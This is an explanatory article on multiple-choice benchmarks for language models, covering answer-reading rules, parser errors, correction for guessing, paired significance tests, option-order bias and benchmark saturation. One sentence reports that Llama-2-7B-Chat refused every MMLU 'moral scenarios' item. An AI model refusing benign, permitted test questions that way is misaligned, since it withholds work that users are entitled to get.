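# Multiple-choice benchmarks for comparing model robustness, and how far their scores can be trusted

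## What is a multiple-choice benchmark, and why use one to compare models?

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure a language model's knowledge or reasoning. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that the test's writers marked as correct. Because the questions and marked answers are fixed, researchers can compare two models on the same test, or compare one model's scores before and after a change. The second comparison measures robustness, which is how well a model's answers or safeguards hold up when the test or the model is altered.

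*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914 and the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917, and attributes its later spread to automatic scoring. By the paper's count, 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, were multiple-choice, as were 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

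### One item and its parts

A school science question from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) shows the parts of a multiple-choice item. The question is "Which element makes up most of the air we breathe?" and the options are carbon (A), nitrogen (B), oxygen (C) and argon (D).

The question, its options and its correct answer together form one item. Nitrogen is the correct answer, and the other three options are distractors. The answer key lists the option that counts as correct for each item, which here is B. The letters are only labels, and the test's writers could have put nitrogen under any of them. Blind guessing would score 25% over many such items, the chance level for four options. Some distractors are more tempting than others. Someone who connects breathing with oxygen and thinks no further would choose oxygen, while almost nobody would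 probably choose carbon.

### Five benchmarks

Most of the research on robustness draws on a handful of item sets.

- Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option items (14,079 of them in the test portion) across 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.
- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built a harder successor with 12,032 items and up to ten options; 83% of items have all ten, the average is 9.47, and the chance level works out at about 11%.
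- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option items in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the selection, two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts did not.
- ARC-Challenge, from Clark and colleagues, has 2,590 school science items (1,172 in the test portion) with three to five options, usually four, and contains only items that two simple programs, a text search and a count of word co-occurrences, both got wrong.
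- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 3,668 four-option items on knowledge that borders on biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

*The WMDP Benchmark* gives 3,668 items in its published version and 4,157 in an early version. The published count matches the subset sizes in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models: 1,273 items on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that a weapon-builder would need. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

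### Three ways to read an answer

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, or text sampled from those probabilities. The tester therefore needs a rule for converting this output into a choice among four options.

One common rule compares letters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to five solved examples, then the new question with its options, then the word "Answer:", and looked at the probability of each letter as the next token. The prediction is

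$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid \text{question, options, "Answer:"}).$$

The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU by this rule, while the three smaller versions scored within about a point of the 25% expected from random guessing.

A tester can instead score the full wording of each option. The model sees the question without the list of options, and the tester computes how probable each option's text is as a continuation. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) writes the score of an option with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ as

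$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Dividing by $T$ keeps long options from losing just because each extra token multiplies in another probability below one. The rule's weakness is that the model never compares the options. One ARC item asks which "item below" does not come from a material grown in nature, but a model scored this way is given only one option at a time. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, argues that ARC-Challenge looked harder than its easy counterpart for modern models mainly because testers scored the options in isolation.

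The third rule lets the model write its response and then extracts the choice from the text, which is called parsing. Only this rule suits a model that writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text before its answer. The first token is then part of the reasoning, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that a probability taken there does not measure the probability of the answer line at the end.

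These rules can give three different answers to one item. Suppose a model, asked about the air we breathe, is about to write: "A common guess is oxygen, but nitrogen makes up most of it." The letter rule may return option A, carbon, because the model's sentence starts with the word "A". The likelihood rule may return oxygen, because "oxygen" and "breathe" often occur together. A person reading the text would record nitrogen.

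The example is invented, but real models have the same problem. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) separates two ways for the letter rule to fail: the response opens with something other than an option letter ("I believe..."), or it opens with an option letter used as an ordinary word. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one behind MMLU-Pro) compared the letter with the written answer on MMLU for six chat-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two disagreed on 51.4% of items, and accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the letter. For Mixtral-8x7B, they disagreed on 9.0%, and the accuracies were 66.3% and 65.9%. Scoring the text doesn't always favor the model, though. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every item in the "moral scenarios" subject,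 so all its written answers there failed, while the letter rule still recorded predictions.

Those models are old now, but the rule for reading a model's answer can still change its measured robustness as well as its accuracy. *Look at the Text* (2024) perturbed the prompts and found that written answers held up better than first-token answers from the same models. A tester who used only the first-token answers would have judged those models less robust than users would have found them.

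### What parsing gets wrong

Most parsers are programs that search a response for a phrase such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such programs identify the answer a response gives. It ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,700 items of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU with four options per question, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Four people then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded the answer each one gave, or that it gave none. The comparison also included xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers from text. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck and reaches 100 when two readers always agree.

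| Reader, compared with human annotators | Question only | Reasoning first | Fixed answer format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probability | 74.7 | n/a | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Annotators with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Automatic answer extractors all work well when the prompt dictates an answer format. They do worst, or close to it, when the model reasons first, as most strong models now do. The errors are big enough to change whether reasoning appears to help. When the models reasoned first, pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of responses and so marked them wrong. Average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with a fixed answer format, so reasoning appeared not to help. When xFinder extracted answers from the same responses, the averages were 60.3%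 and 58.0%, a gain of 2.3 points from reasoning.

xFinder has its own faults. One response argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended "Answer: B. Africa", with Europe as option A. Human annotators treat such a response as having no valid answer; xFinder took the last letter. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses with this kind of contradiction, and the larger xFinder flagged 1.9% of them. A stranger failure appeared when they wrote responses that favoured no option at all. On ARC items, one such prompt led the larger xFinder to return a letter 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those letters matched the answer key. The extractor was solving the items itself, and the tested model would have taken the credit.

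There is no agreed way to handle a response that no parser can read. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues try two patterns and, if neither matches, pick an option at random. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, report two accuracies, one that counts unreadable responses as wrong and one that excludes them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* uses a parser that first checks whether the response's opening character is a valid letter, then searches the lines from the end for a letter standing alone, and finally falls back on the opening character, whatever it is. The first step returns A for the sentence about oxygen and nitrogen above.

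Molfese and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and larger models may follow format instructions more reliably. Still, a gap of two or three points between models is hard to interpret without knowing how many of each model's responses the parser missed.

### What a robustness test can disturb

To test robustness, researchers run the original items, change one thing, run them again and compare the scores. They can change the test by reordering, relabeling or replacing the answer options, or by rewording the prompt. The MMLU-Pro paper reports that scores moved by 4 to 5% on MMLU and about 2% on MMLU-Pro across 24 prompt styles.

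The change may also be to the model itself. Researchers can edit its chain of thought partway through and let it continue, or alter its weights (the numbers it learned in training) through further training, compression or added noise. A company that sells access to a model can also change the version that answers customers' requests, perhaps without telling them, and the test is then used to detect the change. From here on, "tampering" means a deliberate change to a model's weights, internal activations or written reasoning.

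### Why the format suits comparison

Multiple-choice items are convenient for comparing models partly because two testers with the same answer key and the same parsed answers must arrive at the same score. Free-form answers need a judge, and judges may score the same answer differently. Multiple-choice items are also cheap to run, as Hanna and Feng note, because a program does the scoring. This matters for robustness tests, which may need to run the same items dozens of times. Writing the items can be expensive, though. Li and colleagues put the cost of developing WMDP at more than $200,000.

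The score expected from random guessing is known before anyone runs a model, which gives the scale a floor that essay grades lack. On four-option items, that floor is 25%. If a change to the weights takes a model from 60% to 26%, the tester can tell, without a second model for reference, that the model has almost no ability left that can be measured by reading its answers the same way.

The format also works on models without chat training. Such a model only continues text and may never give a clear answer, but it does assign probabilities to "A", "B", "C" and "D", which is how Hendrycks and colleagues could test GPT-3. This matters for robustness because some disturbances damage a model's ability to hold a conversation before they damage what it knows, and we can still score the model from its letter probabilities.

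Finally, wrong answers are useful too, because a log of the run records which distractor the model chose. A tester can see whether a disturbed model's errors are mostly oxygen, the plausible mistake, or are spread over carbon and argon too. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* uses such choices to compare models' errors with those of real students. Two models with the same accuracy can make quite different errors, and in a free-form test a human or another model would have to sort them into kinds.

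### Comparing two models item by item

Because both models answer the same items, the tester can do better than compare two percentages. Take 1,000 items with these results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 700 | 65 |
| Model A wrong | 35 | 200 |

Model A scores 76.5% and model B 73.5%. An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 items. The pooled accuracy is 0.75, so the standard error of the difference is

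$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.0194,$$

and $z = 0.030 / 0.0194 \approx 1.55$, with a p-value of about 0.12. By the usual threshold of 0.05 the tester would report no clear difference.

McNemar's test uses the pairing. The 900 items on which the models are both right or both wrong say nothing about which is better, so the test drops them. That leaves 100 items. If the models were equally accurate, each of these should favour A or B like the toss of a fair coin, and the split should be near 50 to 50. With $b = 65$ and $c = 35$, the statistic is

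$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{30^2}{100} = 9,$$

which on one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.003. The difference is still three points, but now it is unlikely to be luck. The unpaired test missed it because it counted the variation in difficulty between items as noise, although both models faced the same difficulty.

The test requires item-level results, so a published table of accuracies isn't enough. If the models had disagreed on 400 items, 215 in A's favour and 185 in B's, their scores would still be 76.5% and 73.5%, but the statistic would be 900/400 = 2.25 and the p-value about 0.13.

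The same arithmetic works for a single model before and after a disturbance. If A is the original and B is the disturbed version, the table shows 65 items lost and 35 gained, so correctness changed on 100 items even though the net drop was only three points. Hanna and Feng use the exact form of the test, which computes the coin-toss probability directly, to compare ways of prompting four models on 1,140 MMLU items and the 1,172 ARC-Challenge test items. They add a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs many tests, since some will look significant by chance.

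Pairing only helps if the two runs share everything except the thing under study. Four conditions need particular attention:

1. The items must be the same set in the same version. A score on WMDP's early 4,157 items and one on the published 3,668 do not form pairs.
2. The prompt must be the same, including the number of worked examples. The main results table for MMLU-Pro gives every model five examples except two Gemini models, which got none, so those two rows are not quite comparable with the rest.
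3. The reading method must be the same, down to the rule for unreadable responses.
4. The sampling must be the same. Hanna and Feng set the temperature to 0, so that the model takes its most probable token each time, and cap responses at 1,024 tokens. A tighter cap can cut off a long chain of thought before it reaches an answer.

Scoring two models by the same method can still favor one of them. In the figures from *My Answer is C*, Mixtral-8x7B leads Llama-2-7B-Chat by 25.3 points when scored on written answers and by 31.0 points when scored on letters. The lead is almost six points larger on letters because the letter rule lowers Llama-2-7B-Chat's score far more than Mixtral-8x7B's. The obvious remedy is to report both scores where a model allows both readings.

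### The case that the format is flawed but fixable

Balepur and colleagues accept that multiple-choice scoring is efficient and objective, but think the field relies on it too heavily. They cite evidence that models that can recognise a good answer do not consistently produce one. Users also rarely ask models to judge answers, and the paper's authors estimate that 7.2% of queries in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations ask for an evaluation or comparison. Requiring a single correct option is a further problem for commonsense questions. In a study they cite, people rated a distractor the most plausible option more than 20% of the time. They also draw on education research to argue that multiple-choice questions mostly test recall and simple application, because questions that require analysis are hard to write.

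The item sets also have problems. Answers leak into training data. Some items have no correct option or several, and some contain clues that give the answer away. Expert reviewers working on MMLU-Pro found 350 wrong answers among the items that came from MMLU. Sooner or later, the best models also score so high that a benchmark stops separating them.

Balepur and colleagues take a remedy for each fault from human testing. Continually writing new items limits leakage, and educators' checklists catch unanswerable items. To remove clues, the same writer or process should produce both the correct answer and the distractors, and penalising wrong guesses makes any remaining clues less useful. For items that have become too easy, they recommend item response theory, a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's skill, each item's difficulty, and how well the item separates strong test-takers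 from weak ones. An item that weak models get right and strong models get wrong has negative separating power, usually because the answer key is wrong. They also propose changing the format, either by removing the options and grading a short written answer against the key (the approach behind answer matching), or by keeping the options and requiring an explanation that counts towards the score.

Some criticisms of multiple-choice benchmarks matter more than others when measuring robustness. If the aim is to learn whether compression changed a model's answers, it hardly matters that few users ask multiple-choice questions. Leaked answers and clues in the wording of the options matter a great deal, because a model that has memorized the answers or can infer them from the wording can keep its score even after a disturbance has badly damaged the ability being tested.

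Much of the evidence for the remedies in Balepur and colleagues' 2025 position paper comes from human students, so how well the remedies work on language models remains partly open. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that looks for such flaws in existing benchmarks. The 2025 paper's objection to giving up the format is that the main alternative, in which people or models judge responses to typical user requests, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game.

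## How much of a score can guessing explain?

With $k$ options the chance level is $c = 1/k$, so it falls from 25% with four options to 10% with ten. To work out how much of a score $s$ blind guessing explains, suppose that the model knows the answer to a share $\kappa$ of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = \kappa + (1-\kappa)c,$$

and solving for $\kappa$ gives the correction for guessing:

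$$\kappa = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

On the corrected scale, blind guessing scores 0% on average and a perfect model scores 100%. A raw score of 40% becomes $0.15/0.75 = 20\%$ with four answer options and $0.30/0.90 \approx 33\%$ with ten.

Examiners often write the same correction as a penalty. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for each right answer and subtracts $1/(k-1)$ for each wrong one. With four options, 40 right and 60 wrong answers score $40 - 60/3 = 20$ points out of 100, as before. A penalty applied after the run only changes the scale, so it can't reorder two models that took the same four-option test.

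The correction is accurate only if the value of $c$ is, and a tester can check that value by running a program with no ability. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of industrial machines, used a baseline with no language model. After correction, the baseline scored +4.3%, −0.2% and +6.2% on three levels of the benchmark. The researchers traced the 6.2% to a question template that accepted answers within too wide a margin.

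### Partial knowledge

Under the formula, a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options. But on the item about the air we breathe, a model might rule out carbon and argon and still be unable to choose between nitrogen and oxygen. If it can rule out exactly two of the three distractors on every item, it scores 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, as if the model knew a third of the answers, though it knows none of them for certain.

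More generally, a model that rules out $j$ distractors and guesses among the remaining options has a corrected score of

$$\frac{j}{(k-j)(k-1)}.$$

With ten options, a model that rules out two distractors and guesses among the rest scores less than 3% on average after correction for guessing. This is a good argument for long option lists, provided that the extra distractors are plausible. If a model can easily dismiss six of the ten options and guesses among the other four, it scores 25% on average. Correcting for ten options still leaves it with a score of 17%, although it doesn't know any of the answers.

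Testers who can read the model's option probabilities can also use its confidence to look for guesses. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) kept only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.90, and reported how many remained and how accurate they were. In 18 of its 70 diagnostic cases, the options did not include the reference diagnosis, so any answer had to be wrong. The researchers counted how many of these wrong answers would have met the 0.90 threshold.

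### Measuring a loss from the chance level

Suppose that a disturbance takes a model from 60% to 40% on four-option items. It has lost a third of its raw score. On the corrected scale it fell from 46.7% to 20%, a loss of 57%. The factor $1-c$ cancels, so the corrected relative loss is simply

$$\frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}} - c}.$$

Choosing between raw and corrected loss can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model falls from 90% to 55% under the same disturbance. It looks less robust than the first model by raw relative loss (39% against 33%) but more robust by corrected loss (54% against 57%). The corrected figure seems better for showing how much of the measurable ability is gone, but the simplest protection for readers is to print the chance level and both raw scores.

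Agreement rates also need a correction for guessing, because two random guessers will agree on a quarter of four-option items. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model, acting as a judge, agrees with its own earlier answers. It subtracts a baseline of one half for yes/no judgments and one fifth for five-option items.

### Items with different numbers of options

When the number of options $k$ varies between items, a benchmark's chance level is the mean of $1/k$ over the items. The rheumatology study computes it this way. Dividing one by the average number of options gives the wrong answer. If half the items have two options and half have ten, the chance level is 30%, but dividing one by the average of six gives 17%.

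Correcting each item separately can also give a different result from correcting the total. Suppose a test has 100 two-option items and 100 ten-option items, and a model knows all the two-option answers and guesses on the rest. It gets 110 right out of 200, or 55%. Correcting the total gives $0.25/0.70 \approx 36\%$. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, corrects item by item and averages the results, which would give this model 50%, the share it knows. Correcting the total is right only if the model knows short-list and long-list items at the same rate. *AusClinBench* (2026), on Australian clinical rules, extends the item-by-item method to answers with several fields by multiplying the guessing odds, so a yes/no field together with a choice from four has a chance level of one in eight.

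A robustness test can change the chance level by accident. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, rewrote each of 1,273 five-option medical items in 26 ways. Some versions reordered the options or replaced a distractor with "none of the above", and others had only two or three options. The chance level is 20% for the original items and works out at 33% across all the versions. BioMistral, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored 38% on the originals and averaged 58% over the 26 versions, so the changes appeared to improve it. It averaged 43% over the ten versions that kept five options.

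### How far a guesser can stray from 25%

A single guessing run rarely scores exactly at the chance level $c$. Over $n$ items, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. For the 198 items of GPQA Diamond that is 3.1 percentage points, so about 95% of blind guessers score within 6 points of 25%. The same margin is about 4 points on the 408 chemistry items of WMDP and 0.7 points on the 14,079 test items of MMLU. The correction also widens these margins, so 6 points of raw accuracy become 8 on the corrected scale.

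Relative losses are unreliable for weak models when scores are corrected for guessing. A model that drops from 30% to 27% on GPQA Diamond loses 60% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing, but a guesser could plausibly get either score.

The margin grows again if the tester tries several prompts and reports the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, ask what the luckiest of $t$ independent guessers would score. If $F(j)$ is the probability that one guesser gets at most $j$ of $n$ items right, the expected best accuracy is

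$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n} j\,\bigl[F(j)^t - F(j-1)^t\bigr].$$

On GPQA Diamond, the best of ten random guessers is expected to score nearly 30%, and the best of 200 about 34%. The number of items matters more than the number of guessers. On 100 two-option items, the best of ten guessers is expected to score 57.5%. On 1,000 such items, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to get the same expected best score.

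Under the same distribution, a single guesser gets at least 60 of the 198 GPQA items right (30.3%) about 5% of the time, so a score of 60 has a p-value of about 0.05. The best of ten guessers scores that high about 40% of the time.

Yauney and Mimno applied the best-of-several baseline to six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 16 multiple-choice tasks of 32 to 200 items. For each model, task and number of worked examples, they tried up to 200 sets of examples and kept the best score. Of the 288 resulting scores, 255 beat their task's ordinary chance level but only 199 beat the best-of-several baseline, so 22% of the apparent successes were no better than lucky guessing.

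The problem is smaller outside the small models and hard tasks chosen for the study. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of 11 models on 15 tasks, with ten prompts each, 3.3% of the results above ordinary chance failed the stricter test. The baseline may also be too strict, because one model's answers to ten prompts tend to overlap, which gives it fewer chances of a high score by luck than ten independent guessers would have. A tester with enough items can avoid the issue by choosing the prompt on one part of the set and scoring it once on the other, where the ordinary chance level applies.

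Readers can't make these adjustments unless they know how many prompts the tester tried. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 papers from a 2023 conference, all of which studied prompting with examples. Three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and one of those gave the number of times it had used the evaluation set.

### Guessing by position

Guessing at random on four-option items scores 25% on average, however the correct answers are distributed among the letters. Always picking the same letter scores whatever share of the correct answers that letter has. In Hanna and Feng's sample of 1,140 MMLU items, 41 have a correct answer of the "all of the above" kind, and 37 of those have it at D, so always answering D would score 90% on those 41 items. Even random shuffling leaves some imbalance. With 198 four-option items, the most common letter will hold nearly 29% of the correct answers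 on average. For a single ordering, the share of the most common letter is therefore a fairer floor than $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options.

Showing each item in several orders removes the imbalance. *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, introduced a rule called CircularEval, which rotates the options one place at a time until each has been in every position and gives credit only if the model picks the correct content every time. Testers still use it, for instance in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish image benchmark. The rule also needs fewer queries than it seems to, because the tester can stop at the first wrong answer. A blind guesser on four-option items uses 1.33 queries per item on average.

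What the rule catches depends on how the model guesses. The table gives expected scores on four-option items for five imaginary models.

| How the model answers | Average over four rotations | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 0.4% (1 in 256) |
| Picks by wording unrelated to the truth, and sticks to it | 25% | 25% |
| Rules out two distractors, then guesses afresh | 50% | 6% |
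| Knows a third of the answers, guesses afresh on the rest | 50% | 34% |

The last two rows have the same raw and corrected scores, but rotating the answer options distinguishes them. The third row shows a kind of guessing that rotation does not detect. A model that always prefers the longest option, for example, will choose the same content in every rotation. If length is unrelated to correctness, it will be right in all four rotations on a quarter of the items.

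A model that guesses could be right on all ten versions of a five-option item up to one time in five, because its answers to the versions are not independent. Cavalin and colleagues argue that a model which is right on every version must know the answer, since guessing is so unlikely to succeed every time. But that chance is about one in ten million only if the guesses are independent.

Strict scoring can still change a comparison a great deal. On the same 1,273 medical items, Cavalin and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 85% on the originals and was right on all 26 versions of 73% of the items. MedLlama3 fell from 74% to 18%, and BioMedical Llama3, which had scored 73%, fell to 31% and so overtook it. Blind guessing explains only part of such a fall. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each version, independently, would pass all 26 only 26% of the time. Strict scores therefore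 depend on the number of versions as well as on the model. (How real models respond to option order is the subject of the next section.)

Benchmark designers disagree about whether to require a correct answer in every rotation. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) rotates the options but averages the results, arguing that the strict rule lowers scores unfairly when there are many options. Averaging cancels the effect of an unbalanced answer key, but a model that always picks A still scores 25% on four-option items. Under the strict rule, the score expected from guessing also varies with the number of options. A guesser passes both rotations of a two-option item one time in four. *PEARL* (2026), a video benchmark, pads short lists with "None" entries so that every item has four positions and four trials. With this padding, a guesser who never picks "None" passes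 a two-option item one time in 16.

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) removes option positions from seven of its five-option tests by asking a separate yes/no question about each option. All five answers must be right, which random guessing achieves about 3% of the time. Together with similar changes to other tests, this lowered the average guessing score over the whole set from 22.47% to 2.89%. However, as with the likelihood rule, the model can't compare the options.

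### The ceiling

At the other end of the scale, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, or about 190 of 198 items. A better model could improve on only the remaining eight. If a rival answered the same 190 correctly, it would need at least six of those eight to reach a p-value below 0.05 on the exact form of McNemar's test, for a total score of about 99%.

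The other models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 95.3%. All of these scores fall within the 95% Wilson interval around 190 out of 198, a margin of error that stays reliable near 100%, which runs from 92.2% to 97.9%. OpenAI also notes that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting. This again selects the best of several results, which matters more when models are only one or two items apart. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a tracker of published scores, lists a newer result of 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, less than one item above 190 out of 198.

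Some of the last eight items may be impossible to get right except by luck. According to LabIndex, an anonymous tracker, the research group Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of GPQA Diamond items are invalid. The figure is second-hand, but its lower end would fit the scores. If ten items were invalid, a model that solved the other 188 and matched the answer key on a quarter of the invalid ones would score 96%. *AusClinBench* drops any item that no tested model gets right. This rule removes both faulty items and valid but very hard ones, so it can reduce both the errors that limit top scores and the room left for stronger models to improve.

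Evaluators have begun to retire GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page now carries an archive notice and shows that the top three models score between 94.70% and 95.45%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations, and Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give that word a definition. A benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If they are indistinguishable at a low score, it has merely stagnated. The paper's index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with its standard error:

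$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right].$$

By this index, nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, but the label depends heavily on how the standard error is computed. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as if a test with $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$. For the top five GPQA scores in OpenAI's comparison, which span 2.3 points, this gives an index of 0.93, in the "very high" band. With the true count of 198 items, the index is 0.34, which is "moderate". Using true counts barely changes the ordering of benchmarks, but only 18% stay in the same band. With either count, the five models' overall scores are too close to separate them.

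A ceiling does less harm to a before-and-after comparison, because a model at 96% has 190 right answers to lose. It can still hide early damage. If compression lowers a model's probability for the correct option from 0.99 to 0.60, the model will still choose that option and its score won't change. Damage shows up sooner on items the model only just gets right, but a benchmark near its ceiling has few of them.

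## Does the answer change when the options are reordered or relabelled?

An item from ARC-Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC-Challenge, asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat (A), light (B), solar (C) and electrical (D), and heat is correct. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested Phi-3-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, on this item with the options rotated so that each appeared once under every letter. The model picked A in all four orders, so it was right only in the published one. In the other three, "heat" still received 32 to 44% of the probability, but the option at A received more.

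Researchers have known since 2023 that reordering the options can change a model's score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024, first posted in 2023), moved every correct answer to one chosen letter and found that scores changed greatly. They traced much of the effect to models favouring certain letter tokens regardless of the options' content. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) also found that reordering caused large changes, and suggested that this happens when a model gives its top options similar probabilities.

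### Flip rate and RStd on four items

Suppose a model answers four items, each with its options in four rotated orders. The columns below show the correct option's position, the cells show the letter the model picked, and bold marks a right answer.

| | Correct at A | Correct at B | Correct at C | Correct at D | Does the chosen content change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | **A** | **B** | **C** | **D** | No |
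| Item 2 | **A** | A | A | A | Yes |
| Item 3 | B | C | D | A | No, always the same distractor |
| Item 4 | **A** | **B** | A | A | Yes |
| Recall | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | |

The flip rate is the share of items on which the content of the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. Here that is two of four, or 50%. The flip rate doesn't measure correctness, so item 3 counts as stable although the model never gets it right.

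Recall at a letter is the share of items the model gets right when the correct option stands there. RStd is the standard deviation of recall across the letters. With a mean recall of 43.75%,

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{31.25^2 + 6.25^2 + 18.75^2 + 18.75^2}{4}} \approx 20.7 \text{ points}.$$

If the model instead gets item 2 right only when the answer is at A or B, and item 4 right only when it is at C or D, the flip rate is still 50%. But the changes no longer favor any position, so recall is 50% at every letter and RStd is zero.

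Ok and colleagues prove a formula that connects the two measures. If every option appears equally often at every position, then

$$\text{RStd} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD}(h),$$

where $h$ is the recall at each letter among the flipping items alone. The proof is short. An item whose chosen content never changes is right at every letter or wrong at every letter, so it moves all the recalls by the same amount and can't make them uneven. In the table, the two flipping items have recalls of 100%, 50%, 0% and 0%, whose standard deviation is 41.5 points, and half of that is 20.7.

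### Four models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge

Hanna and Feng measured both quantities on GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They requested only a letter in the direct prompt and brief steps before the letter in the reasoning prompt. The table shows their results on 1,140 MMLU items, 20 from each subject, with a chance level of 25%. The last column comes from a separate check in which they sent 100 of the items four times without changing the order.

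| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd (points) | Answer changed over four identical requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.61 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 86.8% | 21.3% | 0.68 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 | 1% |
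| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 75.3% | 33.8% | 3.59 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.81 | 27% |

Direct accuracy was higher on the 1,172 ARC-Challenge items, and the flip rates were lower, at 6.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 14.2% for Qwen and 30.0% for Llama. The chance level is also about 25% on these items.

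Reasoning cut Llama's RStd on MMLU from 5.56 to 0.81 but left its flip rate about the same (the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.6 to +1.6 points). Dividing RStd by the flip rate gives the SD among the flipping items, which fell from about 10 points under the direct prompt to about 1.5 points with reasoning. Llama still changed its answer on half the items, but it no longer did better with the correct option at one letter than at another. Qwen's RStd rose with reasoning, with no clear change in its flip rate. For GPT-4.1 mini, both measures fell.

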